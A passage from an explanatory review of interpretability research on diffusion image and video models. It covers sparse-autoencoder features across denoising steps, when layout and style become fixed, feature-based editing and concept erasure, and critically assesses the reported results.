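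The overlaps could appear without any exploration. If two routes are equally likely, the predicted clean video is an average that shows each faintly. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur lacks meaningful structure, and that the overlaps are clearer in the puzzle-trained model than in general video models. But an average of two sensible routes would also look structured, and training on puzzles could make the overlaps clearer by concentrating the probability on a few of them.

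Their interventions are stronger evidence that the denoising steps matter. Replacing all frames with noise at a single step reduced the model's score on a puzzle benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage, because the model could restore it from neighbouring frames. Sensitivity peaked around steps 20 to 30, when, according to Wang and colleagues, the model has nearly settled on a solution and noise destroys the most progress. Exchanging activations between two runs in a single middle layer at the first step could reverse which object the model selected, so the activations already influenced the choice at that step.

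Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, found that routes settle much sooner. They had Wan2.2 move a character through mazes with obstacles and mapped where motion occurred in each predicted clean video. On 163 small mazes, the map at step 5 of 40 had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the final one. Adding noise back and continuing from there rarely changed the route. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new routes differed from the old by at most 0.25, while routes from different starting noises differed by 0.68.

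As with images, this lets researchers stop poor runs early. Finishing ten videos takes 400 steps. With the same 400 steps, Newman and colleagues could run 73 candidates for five steps each and finish the best one. They chose it using a program that was given the positions of the obstacles and the goal. Ordinary sampling needed 3.3 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy, not counting the computation needed to decode the early predictions.

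Wang and colleagues also describe cases in which the model corrects itself, such as a rotated arrangement of cubes that starts with the wrong number and ends with the right one. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in four open video models. They labelled the visible solution at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40 and counted the changes between consecutive checkpoints. At most 0.9% of cases changed from wrong to right in any interval, and none did after step 10. Between steps 10 and 20, as many as 24.8% changed from one wrong solution to another, so solutions to these harder and more varied tasks kept changing well after step 5. Open models rarely solve such tasks, so they have few right answers to switch to. The result shows that self-correction is rare on difficult puzzles, but it may be more common on puzzles that a model usually solves.

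## Image features of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the start, middle and end of generation

Switching the prompt during generation shows when an image stops responding to new words, but not what the denoiser's activations represent at that point. Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations at the start, middle and end of generation. They used these features to predict where objects would appear in the finished image, then changed the same features to test whether the image changed accordingly.

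### A separate dictionary for each block and step

The researchers ran 200,000 prompts through the model with 50 DDIM steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. At the first, middle and last steps, they saved activations from three blocks of the U-Net: the bottleneck, a nearby downsampling block and a nearby upsampling block. The bottleneck has an 8 × 8 grid of positions and the other two have 16 × 16, with 1,280 numbers per position.

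Each block adds to the running sum that passes through the network, and the researchers saved only this addition. If the sum at some position is (5, 2) before the block and (5, 3) after it, the SAE receives (0, 1). Its features therefore describe only what that block adds.

Every SAE has 5,120 features and describes one position at a time with the 10 or 20 strongest. The team also trained separate SAEs for guidance's two passes, with and without the prompt. Three blocks, three steps and two passes make 18 combinations. For the pass with the prompt, SAEs with 20 active features explained these shares of the variance:

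| Block | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 60.5% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Bottleneck | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Up | 65.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |

At least a third of the variance is therefore missing from the features in every case.

A dictionary for a single step can fit that step closely and show what the block represents then, without mixing in other steps. But feature 100 at the first step and feature 100 at the middle step come from different dictionaries, so they may be unrelated. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, object that separate dictionaries don't preserve a feature's identity across steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, note that Tinaz and colleagues could relate features across steps only afterwards, and instead train one dictionary on whole runs.

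### Naming features by segmentation

Researchers often name an SAE feature by giving a language model the captions of the pictures that activate the feature most and asking what the captions have in common. Tinaz and colleagues instead compared each feature's map with the outlines of objects, much as Network Dissection does for single units. They avoided language models because these can invent objects, change their answers with the wording of the instructions, and cost too much to run on many pictures.

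The researchers generated pictures from 40,000 new prompts and saved the features during generation. Three existing vision models then labelled the finished pictures. RAM listed the objects, Grounding DINO located them and SAM traced their outlines. To turn a feature's map into an outline, the researchers scaled its strengths to between 0 and 1 and kept every position above 0.1. If the intersection over union (IoU) of this outline and an object's was greater than 0.5, they added the object's name to the feature's list.

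Suppose a dog covers 10 positions of the bottleneck's grid, and a feature is active at 12 positions, including 8 of the dog's. The IoU is 8/14, or 0.57, so the feature is named "dog". A feature that is active only on the dog's head, at 3 of the 10 positions, has an IoU of 0.3 and doesn't get the name.

The lists can contain only names that the vision models produce. One feature's list included "grass", "lawn", "football field" and "golf course". A person might call the feature "grass", but it could also respond to flat green surfaces, which the method cannot describe. Several features often covered the same bowl of food, and the researchers suggest that one might stand for "food" and another for "round".

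Other features don't match objects. Some are active across the whole picture and may represent its style or setting. Others respond only to a particular corner, edge or line of the grid, whatever the picture shows. Tinaz and colleagues think the SAE may use these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features, since TopK lets it use a fixed number at every position.

The names on a feature's list became more consistent as generation went on. The researchers measured this with Word2Vec, a tool that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The average similarity between the names' vectors and their feature's mean vector rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.64 at the middle and 0.66 at the end. Meanwhile, the average similarity between different features' mean vectors fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and then 0.34. This fits the idea that features become more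 specific, but a feature with a single name always gets a perfect score on the first measure, so shorter lists could explain part of the rise.

### Predicting the layout from the first step

The lists make it possible to predict where an object will appear before the picture is finished:

1. At each position, find the strongest features and look up their object names.
2. Average the Word2Vec vectors of those names, which gives a rough map of meanings across the picture.
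3. Take the vector of a noun in the prompt, such as "church", and compute its cosine similarity with the vector at each position.
4. Mark the positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold as the predicted outline of the church.

The team tested this on 5,000 new prompts, using every noun that Word2Vec knew and the vision models found in the finished picture. Outlines predicted from first-step bottleneck features had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the final ones. These features come from the middle of the denoiser's first pass, and even at the end of that pass, the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable. For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", the features already gave the general location of each object.

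An IoU of 0.26 means that two outlines of equal size share about 41% of their area, so the prediction is rough. Chen and colleagues' probe reached the equivalent of about 0.72 at step 5 of 15, but they trained it on outlines, and it only had to find the main object. Tinaz and colleagues' method has to find every noun, and each position in the bottleneck covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 512 × 512 picture.

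The score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a guess would get. If an object covers a quarter of the picture, an outline around the whole picture has an IoU of 0.25. Guesses can also use typical positions, because skies are usually at the top and people near the middle. A useful baseline would test the outlines predicted for one picture on another picture with the same noun, but Tinaz and colleagues don't report one.

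They found that features from the pass with an empty prompt also predicted the rough layout at the first step, although less accurately, which makes this baseline more important. At that step, the denoiser has received only random noise and an empty prompt, so its activations can't depend on the image's prompt. The starting noise may already make objects more likely to appear in certain places. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) supports this explanation for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In 512 pictures covering eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds, each of eight starting noises had its own areas where objects tended to appear. Alternatively, part of the score may reflect typical positions, which would be the same for any noise.

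The up block gave the most accurate outlines and the bottleneck the least accurate, as expected from its coarser grid. In all three blocks, the IoU rose between the first and middle steps and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout is mostly settled by the middle of generation. They also attribute the levelling off to the outlines from the vision models, which were often less accurate than the ones predicted from late features and so limit the score even when a prediction is good.

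Greater detail can also lower the IoU score. At the middle step, the predicted outline of a church covered the whole building, while at the last step it left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features covered those areas instead. If doors and windows make up 15% of the church, a perfect outline of the rest has an IoU of 0.85 with the whole building. The levelling off alone therefore doesn't show that the layout has stopped changing.

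### Placing an object and adding a style

To find out whether the features affect the picture, the researchers edited the bottleneck's activations. One edit tries to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the picture. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the block's addition at position $(i,j)$, $S$ the positions in the chosen quarter, and $C$ the features whose lists include the object's name, with directions $f_c$. The edited addition is

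$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\,\lVert z_{ij}\rVert \sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{if } (i,j)\in S\\[4pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$z_{ij}$ is the list of feature strengths at position $(i, j)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit. The researchers wanted to raise the object's features inside the quarter and set them to zero elsewhere. They didn't decode an edited list of strengths because that would have lost everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. The formula only approximates their aim, because outside the quarter it subtracts one unit regardless of the feature's strength. For example, a "dog" feature there falls from 3 to 2, or from 0 to −1, instead of being set to 0.

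The other edit adds a single style feature $c$ at every position:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{k,l}\lVert z_{kl}\rVert}\, f_c$$

The values of $\beta$ in the two formulas aren't comparable. The style edit divides a $\beta$ of 10 among 64 positions, which gives about 0.16 each. The early layout edit uses a $\beta$ of 4,000. If two features are active at a position with strengths 3 and 4, then $\lVert z_{ij}\rVert$ is 5 and the edit adds 20,000 units of each direction. Such an edit can show that a direction is able to produce an object, but it gives much weaker evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength.

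### Results at each stage

The researchers divided generation into an early stage (the first 40%), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final stage (the last 20%). The main tests used three objects (bee, book and dog) and three features chosen for their style: a cartoon look, paintings, and beaches with sea and sand.

Layout edits in the early stage moved the objects to the chosen quarter and preserved other content, such as a flower. In the middle stage, they distorted the picture without moving the main objects, and in the final stage they changed only small details. Early style edits drastically changed the composition but did not produce the style at any strength. Style edits in the middle stage added a cartoon look or a sandy texture while leaving the objects in place, and the effect was stronger for larger $\beta$. In the final stage, style edits changed only fine texture.

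The appendix reports tests of this on more pictures. For layout, the team used ten objects and located the object's centre in each edited picture with CLIPSeg, a segmentation model. For style, they edited pictures from 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as a success if it increased the CLIP similarity between the picture and the feature's object names. A visual change score of 0 means the pictures are identical.

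| Measure | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Style edit increased CLIP similarity | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average change in CLIP similarity | +0.007 | +0.021 | +0.006 |
| Visual change from the style edit | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The early layout result is clear, but the later failures are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The researchers used a $\beta$ of 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage, both far below the early value, and the final stage has half as many steps as the others. A larger $\beta$ might not have helped, though, since the middle edits were already causing distortions.

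Measuring the object's centre can also hide a partial success. In one picture, the team tried during the middle stage to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, but a teacup in the top left turned into another book. This edit would probably count as a failure, because the large book would still dominate the measured centre. New objects can apparently still replace old ones at this stage, even if the main object no longer moves. That agrees with Sammani and colleagues' finding that switching the prompt around the middle of generation could often add glasses.

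The style test counts any increase in CLIP similarity as a success, however small. A change with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time, so success rates of 69% and 78% are weaker evidence than they seem. The average increase is better evidence for the middle stage, where it was about three times as large as in the other stages. Sammani and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether the style was present, which may partly explain why their prompt switches stopped working for style so much earlier.

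The choice of features also favoured the middle stage. The researchers picked the three style features by inspecting pictures for the middle step, then looked for features with similar object names at the other steps. An early feature can share those names without representing a style. Tinaz and colleagues partly addressed this in an earlier workshop version of the paper, where they chose four features directly from the first step because their top pictures looked alike, including comic book covers and computer screens. Adding these features gave pictures with similar lines and edges, but no recognisable artistic style.

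### Paths around the bottleneck

Tinaz and colleagues suggest that early layout edits need such a large $\beta$ because some information bypasses them. A U-Net's *skip connections* carry activations directly from the down blocks to the up blocks, so the up blocks still receive information about the original layout after an edit in the bottleneck. They also mention the pass with the empty prompt, which the edit doesn't change.

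The guidance formula makes the empty prompt a less likely cause, at least within a single step. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined noise estimate is 8.5 times the estimate with the prompt minus 7.5 times the estimate without it. Guidance therefore multiplies a change by 8.5 if the edit affects only the estimate with the prompt, but leaves the change the same size if the edit affects both estimates equally.

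*Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for the role of skip connections. Schaerf's team generated two pictures with Stable Diffusion 2 from the same starting noise and copied parts of one run into the other. Copying the bottleneck changed the picture almost imperceptibly. Copying one group of skip connections from a picture of an elephant into a picture of a zebra gave the elephant's outline and savannah background, with the zebra's stripes and colours. Most of the layout therefore seems to bypass the bottleneck in that model. Kwon and colleagues' successful bottleneck edits don't contradict this, because their U-Nets worked on pixels and were trained on narrower sets of images, such as faces.

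If a bottleneck edit fails in the middle stage, the layout may no longer be able to change, or the skip connections may now carry a clearer description of it that the edit can't override. Chen and colleagues edited the up blocks, which are closer to the output, and could no longer move objects after about the first third of generation. This suggests the first explanation, that the layout settles early, though the exact time may differ from one edit to another.

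All these tests of SAE features used one model, released in 2022. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar features in diffusion transformers such as FLUX, because they think the task of removing noise matters more than the architecture. They also expect a transformer to avoid the leakage problem, since it has no U-Net skip connections around a bottleneck, but they didn't test either prediction.

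## Following one feature through the whole generation

Tinaz and colleagues' separate dictionaries describe each step closely, but researchers can't use them to follow a feature from one step to the next. That requires one dictionary that covers every step. With a shared dictionary, though, it is hard to tell when anything new appeared, because most of an activation's content carries over between steps and the same features stay active for much of the run.

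*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on one-step runs of SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL distilled to need only one to four steps. The SAEs still explained much of the variance in SDXL's ordinary 20-step run. In that run, the set of active features settled quickly, and for most of the run it overlapped heavily with the set at the previous step.

*TA-SAE* (2026) describes two more ways a shared dictionary can fail. In *temporal feature absorption*, one feature changes its meaning during generation, for example from round shapes to apples. In *temporal feature splitting*, a concept moves from one feature to another. Neither failure necessarily raises the reconstruction error, so the usual checks can miss both.

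### TIDE: adjusting activations for the noise level

As the noise falls, a model's activations change in size and average value whatever the picture shows. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, correct for this before the activation $x$ reaches the SAE's encoder:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1+\text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and shift from the noise level $t$. Suppose that early in generation a patch with a dog is at (1, 5) and one without is at (0, 5), while near the end they are at (2, 0) and (0, 0). Multiplying the early pair by a scale of 2 and adding a shift of (0, −10) also gives (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the same encoder weights can detect the dog at both steps.

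The team trained one such SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, on captioned pictures with added noise. On held-out pictures, the adjustment lowered the mean squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity from 0.962 to 0.964. The benefit was much larger in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which used the same kind of adjustment on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast image generator. Without the adjustment, the sparse networks for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

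A cosine similarity of 0.96 is high for an SAE, but TIDE uses many features to describe each patch. Its default dictionary has 73,728 features and a "sparsity" of 5%. If that means 5% of the features are active at once, TIDE describes each patch with about 3,700 features, compared with 10 or 20 in Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs.

Huang and colleagues also generated images using reconstructed activations in place of the originals. In the main comparison, FID (lower is better) rose from 7.30 to 7.45 with TIDE and to 7.93 with an ordinary SAE. In the second-to-last block, the ordinary SAE did better, with 7.34 against TIDE's 7.64, so conditioning on the noise level doesn't always help. In the fourth block, TIDE's reconstruction raised FID to 10.49.

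To see what the features represent, the researchers took 1,000 pictures of a chosen target, averaged their features and looked for the patches most similar to that average. This search found eagles' beaks, shadows, and near and far parts of scenes. So the features together carry this information, but the search doesn't show that any single feature represents "beak".

TIDE is better suited to recognising the same content at different steps than to dating its arrival. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a term in the training loss that penalises differences between neighbouring steps:

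$$\lambda\,\lVert F_t - F_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

They still found abrupt changes at the step when contours appeared, which fits the coarse-to-fine account of generation. They acknowledge that edits made with TIDE fall short in complex scenes, and suspect that the limit on active features is the cause.

### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four blocks and 50 steps

TIDE needs a new dictionary for every layer. In SharedSAE, Lei and Yao use a single dictionary for four blocks of SDXL's U-Net (one down block, the bottleneck and two up blocks) and all 50 denoising steps. They take what block $b$ adds to the running sum and divide it by the typical size of that block's additions, so that blocks with large activations don't dominate. For the result $x$, the SAE computes

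$$A_b(x) = x + U_bV_b\,x$$

$$u = E\bigl(A_b(x)-\beta_x\bigr) + \beta_z + \phi(t) + \phi'(b,t)$$

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(u)), \qquad \hat x = Dz + \beta_x$$

The encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$ are the same everywhere, and $\beta_x$ and $\beta_z$ are learned constants. Each block has its own small adapter, $U_bV_b$, which can adjust the input in only 16 directions. The terms $\phi$ and $\phi'$ raise or lower each feature's score depending on the step. A feature with a score of 0.5 might get +1 at an early step and −1 at a late one, which gives strengths of 1.5 and 0. The dictionary has 10,240 features, of which 20 are active at each position.

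Another term in the loss pulls each block's average feature strengths towards those of the bottleneck. If the same feature appears in two blocks, this may be partly due to the training and not only to how SDXL represents the concept.

SharedSAE left 0.400 of the variance unexplained, averaged over the four blocks, while Surkov and colleagues' SAEs, with a separate dictionary of the same width for each block, left 0.492. SharedSAE also has fewer parameters, 28.1 million instead of 104.9 million. But the errors come from different settings, because the separate SAEs ran as trained, for one denoising step without guidance, while SharedSAE had to reconstruct a 50-step run. The number of active features may also differ. Surkov and colleagues used 10 when they varied the width of their dictionaries, and found that more active features always explained more variance. The comparison shows that sharing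 a dictionary doesn't have to ruin reconstruction, but not that sharing improves it.

Lei and Yao then tested whether the same concept leads to the same features each time. For eight objects, they picked the ten features that best separated prompts with the object from matched prompts without it. They compared these lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. When they changed only the starting noise, the overlap was 0.525, or about seven shared features out of ten. The separate SAEs reached 0.737, or between eight and nine. The two methods were about equal when they changed the prompts instead (0.811 and 0.803). Lei and Yao suggest that differences between starting noises accumulate over 50 steps, and they average over several starting noises in their other experiments.

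### Concepts move to later blocks

Because all four blocks share a dictionary, Lei and Yao could compare where a concept's features were active at each step. The down block usually contributed most throughout, but its share fell during generation while the shares of the bottleneck and one up block grew. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, they show a feature in the down block that is active early and then fades, and another in the up block that takes over later.

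The features for a concept also changed within each block. In the down block, the average overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485. Lei and Yao interpret this as the model using different features in succession. *TA-SAE* would classify the same change as temporal feature splitting, a fault of the dictionary. The feature strengths can't show which interpretation is right, because the same pattern could appear whether the SAE divides one steady direction among several features or correctly separates directions that the model uses at different times.

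The timing terms could also produce some of the shift between blocks. If a feature has a strength of 6 in the down block and 2 in the up block, the down block's share is 75%. Raising the shared term $\phi$ by 2 makes the strengths 8 and 4, and the share falls to 67% even though the activations are the same. Repeating the measurement with a version trained without the timing terms would test this directly. Lei and Yao trained such a version, but used it to test how consistent a concept's selected features stayed when they shifted the range of steps used to select them. The overlap was 0.720, compared with 0.735 for the full model, but this doesn't measure how much the timing terms contribute to the shift between blocks.

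Mazur and colleagues found a different kind of change in FLUX.1-schnell, a four-step image generator whose image features depend less on the text at later steps. They trained *transcoders*, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, and used them to trace which earlier features and inputs contributed to a given image feature. Averaged over 20 image features, the share of these contributions from text tokens fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Some decline is inevitable because the image starts as noise and contributes little at first. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text share fell only to about 36%.

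An intervention supported this timing. Suppressing a group of text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures. Suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it, so by then the cat no longer depended on those features.

### Erasing concepts with SharedSAE

*Concept erasure* tries to stop a generator from drawing something while leaving everything else alone. It can serve as a test of features, because removing features that really carry a concept should remove the concept from the picture. Lei and Yao choose ten features for each block by comparing matched prompts, leaving out any that are active more than 90% of the time. At every step they then change the block's output $h$ to

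$$h - \lambda\,\sigma_b\sum_j z_j\,g_j\,w_j\,D_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's current strength and $D_j$ is its direction. The weight $g_j$ is larger for higher-ranked features, $w_j$ depends on the step, and $\sigma_b$ restores the block's original scale.

With $\lambda$ and both weights at 1, the edit would cancel a feature's contribution. Lei and Yao set $\lambda$ to 5 for nudity and 10 for other concepts. With $\lambda$ at 5, a feature of strength 2 would drop to −8, although a cap on the total change limits the effect. The edit therefore both deletes features and steers the picture away from the concept.

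The nudity test used I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and NudeNet, an automatic detector. NudeNet flagged 139 of the original pictures, and only one after the edit. All 139 had scored above the detector's threshold, so almost any disturbance might push a few borderline cases below it. On a standard subset of 142 prompts, which avoids this selection, the number of flagged pictures fell from 59 to 1, while the best of the five other methods left 16.

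The large drop is good evidence that the chosen directions affect the picture, but weaker evidence of how specific they are. NudeNet's categories include bellies, armpits and feet, and the one remaining detection was a foot, so an edit that covered or removed people in general would also produce a large drop. Lei and Yao report no comparison with an equally large change along random features. Since they edited 40 block–feature combinations at all 50 steps, the result also can't show what any one feature does at a particular step.

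Erasure can reduce image quality. Huang and colleagues report that TIDE reduced the success rate of unsafe prompts on I2P from 17.8% to 0.64%, but FID worsened from 16.4 to 19.7. Another method based on sparse autoencoders reached 0.42% with an FID of 18.6.

One SharedSAE feature ranked among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses and followed the animal's body in each case, so suppressing it to remove horses would probably affect cats and dogs too. In failed cases, erasing a horse or a motorcycle could produce a person with a similar outline, which suggests that the layout had settled independently of the object's identity. When Lei and Yao erased a green truck, the truck disappeared but its green spread into the background.

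Styles were harder to erase. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour styles without fully removing them. Cyberpunk's neon light and reflections spread across the whole scene, and many of the relevant features are active so often that the 90% rule excludes them. Lei and Yao conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right features.

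### Decomposing only what the last step doesn't predict

Yeung and colleagues designed their dictionary to date changes. They saved the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5's bottleneck at six points, about ten steps apart, and rescaled them. With $a_i$ for the activation at point $i$, they fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the one before and kept the remainder:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

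The prediction was quite good, explaining 67% of the variance at the later five points. Assuming no change at all would explain 57%. A single SAE then decomposed the first activation and the five remainders together:

$$[\,a_0,\ r_1,\ r_2,\ r_3,\ r_4,\ r_5\,]$$

A feature has one strength for the entire run at a given position in the image, and its direction has six parts, one for each point. To express this direction as ordinary activations, the researchers carry each part forward with the linear prediction. If $u_i$ is the part for point $i$, the feature's path is

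$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

Suppose something appears at the third point with strength 8 and then halves at each later point, giving 0, 0, 8, 4, 2, 1. If the linear model has learned this halving, the remainders are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. An SAE trained on the original activations needs a feature that covers the last four points, because one confined to the third would leave a squared error of 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. An SAE trained on the remainders can use a feature confined to the third point with no error. Carrying that feature forward with the linear model recovers 0, 0, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the feature marks when the change began and still describes its whole course.

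Yeung and colleagues prove that their method amounts to reconstructing the original activations with a different measure of error:

$$(a-\hat a)^\top M\,(a-\hat a), \qquad M = L^\top\Sigma^{-2}L$$

Here $a$ is a single list of the activations from all six points, $L$ subtracts the linear prediction from each, and $\Sigma$ contains the scales of the results. This measure counts an error only once if it enters at one point and then fades as predicted, whereas the ordinary squared error counts it again at every later point.

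For comparison, the researchers trained another SAE, with the same number of features and the same sparsity, on the six original activations joined together. For each feature, they measured how much its path departed from the linear prediction at each of the five transitions. For 64% of the residual SAE's features, a single transition accounted for at least three fifths of the total squared departure, compared with 4% of the other SAE's features.

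That gap depends partly on how it was measured, because the measurement uses the same linear model that the residual SAE trained on. When the team used plain differences between neighbouring points instead, the shares were 59% and 37%. The residual SAE's features were still more concentrated in time, but by much less.

Identifying when a feature is active during generation is also easier than identifying what it represents. In the researchers' examples, an early feature responded most to pictures of women, a middle one to house fronts with lawns or driveways, and a late one to necklaces on display busts. They chose the necklace feature from eight late candidates because it was the only one whose top six pictures shared an object. The other late candidates were active mostly at the edge of the picture.

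### Recovering the time of a prompt switch

The measurements above concern the shape of the features, so Yeung and colleagues also tested whether they could use the features to tell when a change occurred during generation. For 290 pairs of prompts, they switched from one prompt to the other at step 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50. A linear classifier then predicted the switching step from the differences in feature strengths between runs with and without the switch. It was right 45% of the time with the residual SAE and 31% with the SAE trained on original activations, compared with 25% for guessing.

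An early switch changes the picture more than a late one, so the size of the difference gives a clue to when the switch happened. Scaling all the differences to the same length removes this clue. Accuracy then rose to 0.54 for the residual SAE and fell to 0.27 for the other, so which features change in the residual SAE depends on the timing of the switch. Accuracy was 0.60 with the activations themselves, so the SAE loses some of the information. The residual SAE's advantage over the other also depends on dictionary size. With 15,360 features instead of 3,840, accuracy before scaling was 0.35 against 0.33, too small a gap to be sure of.

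A second test dispenses with the classifier. It takes the five features whose strengths changed most and adds up their time profiles:

$$E_i = \sum_k |\Delta h_k|\,\rho_{k,i}$$

$\Delta h_k$ is the change in feature $k$'s strength, and $\rho_{k,i}$ is how strongly that feature acts at transition $i$. The estimated time of the switch is the first transition at which $E_i$ reaches half its maximum. For example, suppose there are four transitions and two features. One feature changes by 1 and has the profile (2, 0, 0, 0), and the other changes by 3 and has the profile (0, 2, 0, 0). The sums $E_i$ are then 2, 6, 0 and 0, so the estimate is the second transition.

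This rule found the right transition in 60% of cases with the residual SAE. With the other SAE it was right in 25%, no better than chance, because it almost always chose the first transition. As a control, the team used the new prompt from the beginning, and the residual SAE correctly identified the first transition for 260 of 290 pairs. The 60% figure depends on the choice of rule, though. The analysis the researchers specified in advance, which weighted the features by their importance to the classifier and chose the highest peak, scored 36% against 25%.

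The method also works on a transformer, DiT-XL/2, which generates pictures from ImageNet class labels. Yeung and colleagues switched the label at one of three points and compared the residual SAE with a single TIDE-style dictionary conditioned on the noise level. Using the five most informative features, the classifier was right 62% of the time with the residual SAE and 54% with the TIDE-style dictionary, where chance is 33%. Using all features, it was right 80% of the time with the residual SAE and 51% with the TIDE-style dictionary.

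This second experiment is a weaker test of the features because the overall size of the change was enough to identify when the switch happened. Using size alone, accuracy was about 0.85 for the residual SAE and 0.90 for the TIDE-style SAE, better than either achieved using its features. With size removed, the residual SAE was still much more accurate when all features were used, but the two were equally accurate when only five were used.

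### Good reconstruction and good timing are different goals

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues compared four designs at similar sparsity. The accuracies are for the prompt switch, and the last two columns give the share of variance explained:

| What the SAE reconstructs | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Original activations | Remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation and remainders, one dictionary | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
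| Joined original activations, one dictionary | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| First activation and remainders, one dictionary per point | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Each activation separately, one shared dictionary | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The separate dictionaries best identified when the switch happened, since each of their features belongs to only one point, but they can't follow a feature from one point to the next. The two designs that reconstruct the original activations explained them best but were worst at identifying when the switch happened. They use many of their limited number of active features to represent content that was already there. Which dictionary is better depends on whether one wants to know what the activations contain at a step or what has just entered them, so reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose between them.

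*TA-SAE* learns a persistence coefficient for each feature in a single dictionary. This lets training keep some features stable between neighbouring steps while others respond to brief changes. On one block of FLUX.1-dev, the paper reports less absorption and splitting with no loss in standard measures of quality.

The residual SAE can place a change only within an interval of about ten steps. It also counts content as new even when that content can be predicted nonlinearly from the previous step. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each model and trained each version of the SAE once. The five features that helped to date a switch couldn't be used to identify the kind of edit, such as a change of colour or object.

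The features' better dates also do not make them better for steering images. The researchers used each dictionary to steer images towards a new prompt and compared the gain in CLIP similarity at the same amount of visual change. At the smaller of two amounts, the gain was 0.18 for the residual SAE and between 0.10 and 0.20 for the other SAEs, with widely overlapping margins of error. Adding the difference between average activations, without a dictionary, gave a gain of 0.14.

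## Whether a feature that can be named can also be used to change the image

People usually name a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature after the images that activate it, and the SAE's encoder determines which images those are. To change an image, they add the feature's direction, which comes from the decoder, to the model's activations. A feature can therefore have an accurate name and still have no useful effect on the image when its direction is added.

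### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues tested both uses on SDXL Turbo, which can make a picture in one step. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. The researchers removed each block's contribution in turn, then trained SAEs on the four blocks that mattered most, using 1.5 million prompts. For a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, the most active features suggested a different role for each block:

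| Block | Apparent role | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Composition | Party decorations, the sloth's face |
| Middle | Unclear, often tied to position | Left part of a face, left border of the main object |
| First up block | Local detail | Suit buttons, collars |
| Second up block | Colour, texture and style | Animal hair, lighting |

Measurements over many features support this division. Regions that activated the same feature varied less in colour for the second up block than for the other blocks. Changing a feature in either up block mostly affected the region where it was active, while changing one in the down block affected the rest of the picture almost as much as the active region. Surkov and colleagues tentatively suggest that the blocks of this one-step model work in roughly the order that slower models follow over many steps, with composition first and style last.

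GPT-4o was shown pictures in which a feature was inactive, weakly active and strongly active, and was asked to name the feature in at most 15 words, which gave names such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". This method worked only for the down block, because GPT-4o described the subtler features elsewhere poorly.

The researchers then tested whether each name described both what activates the feature and what the feature produces. They generated pictures from the 100 prompts most similar to each name, and the feature was active in 60% of them on average, compared with 6% for random prompts. They also generated pictures from an empty prompt with only that feature switched on. These had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 with the feature's name, compared with 0.21 for the pictures that activated the feature most and 0.12 for random pictures. Features in this block can therefore usually produce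 what they respond to.

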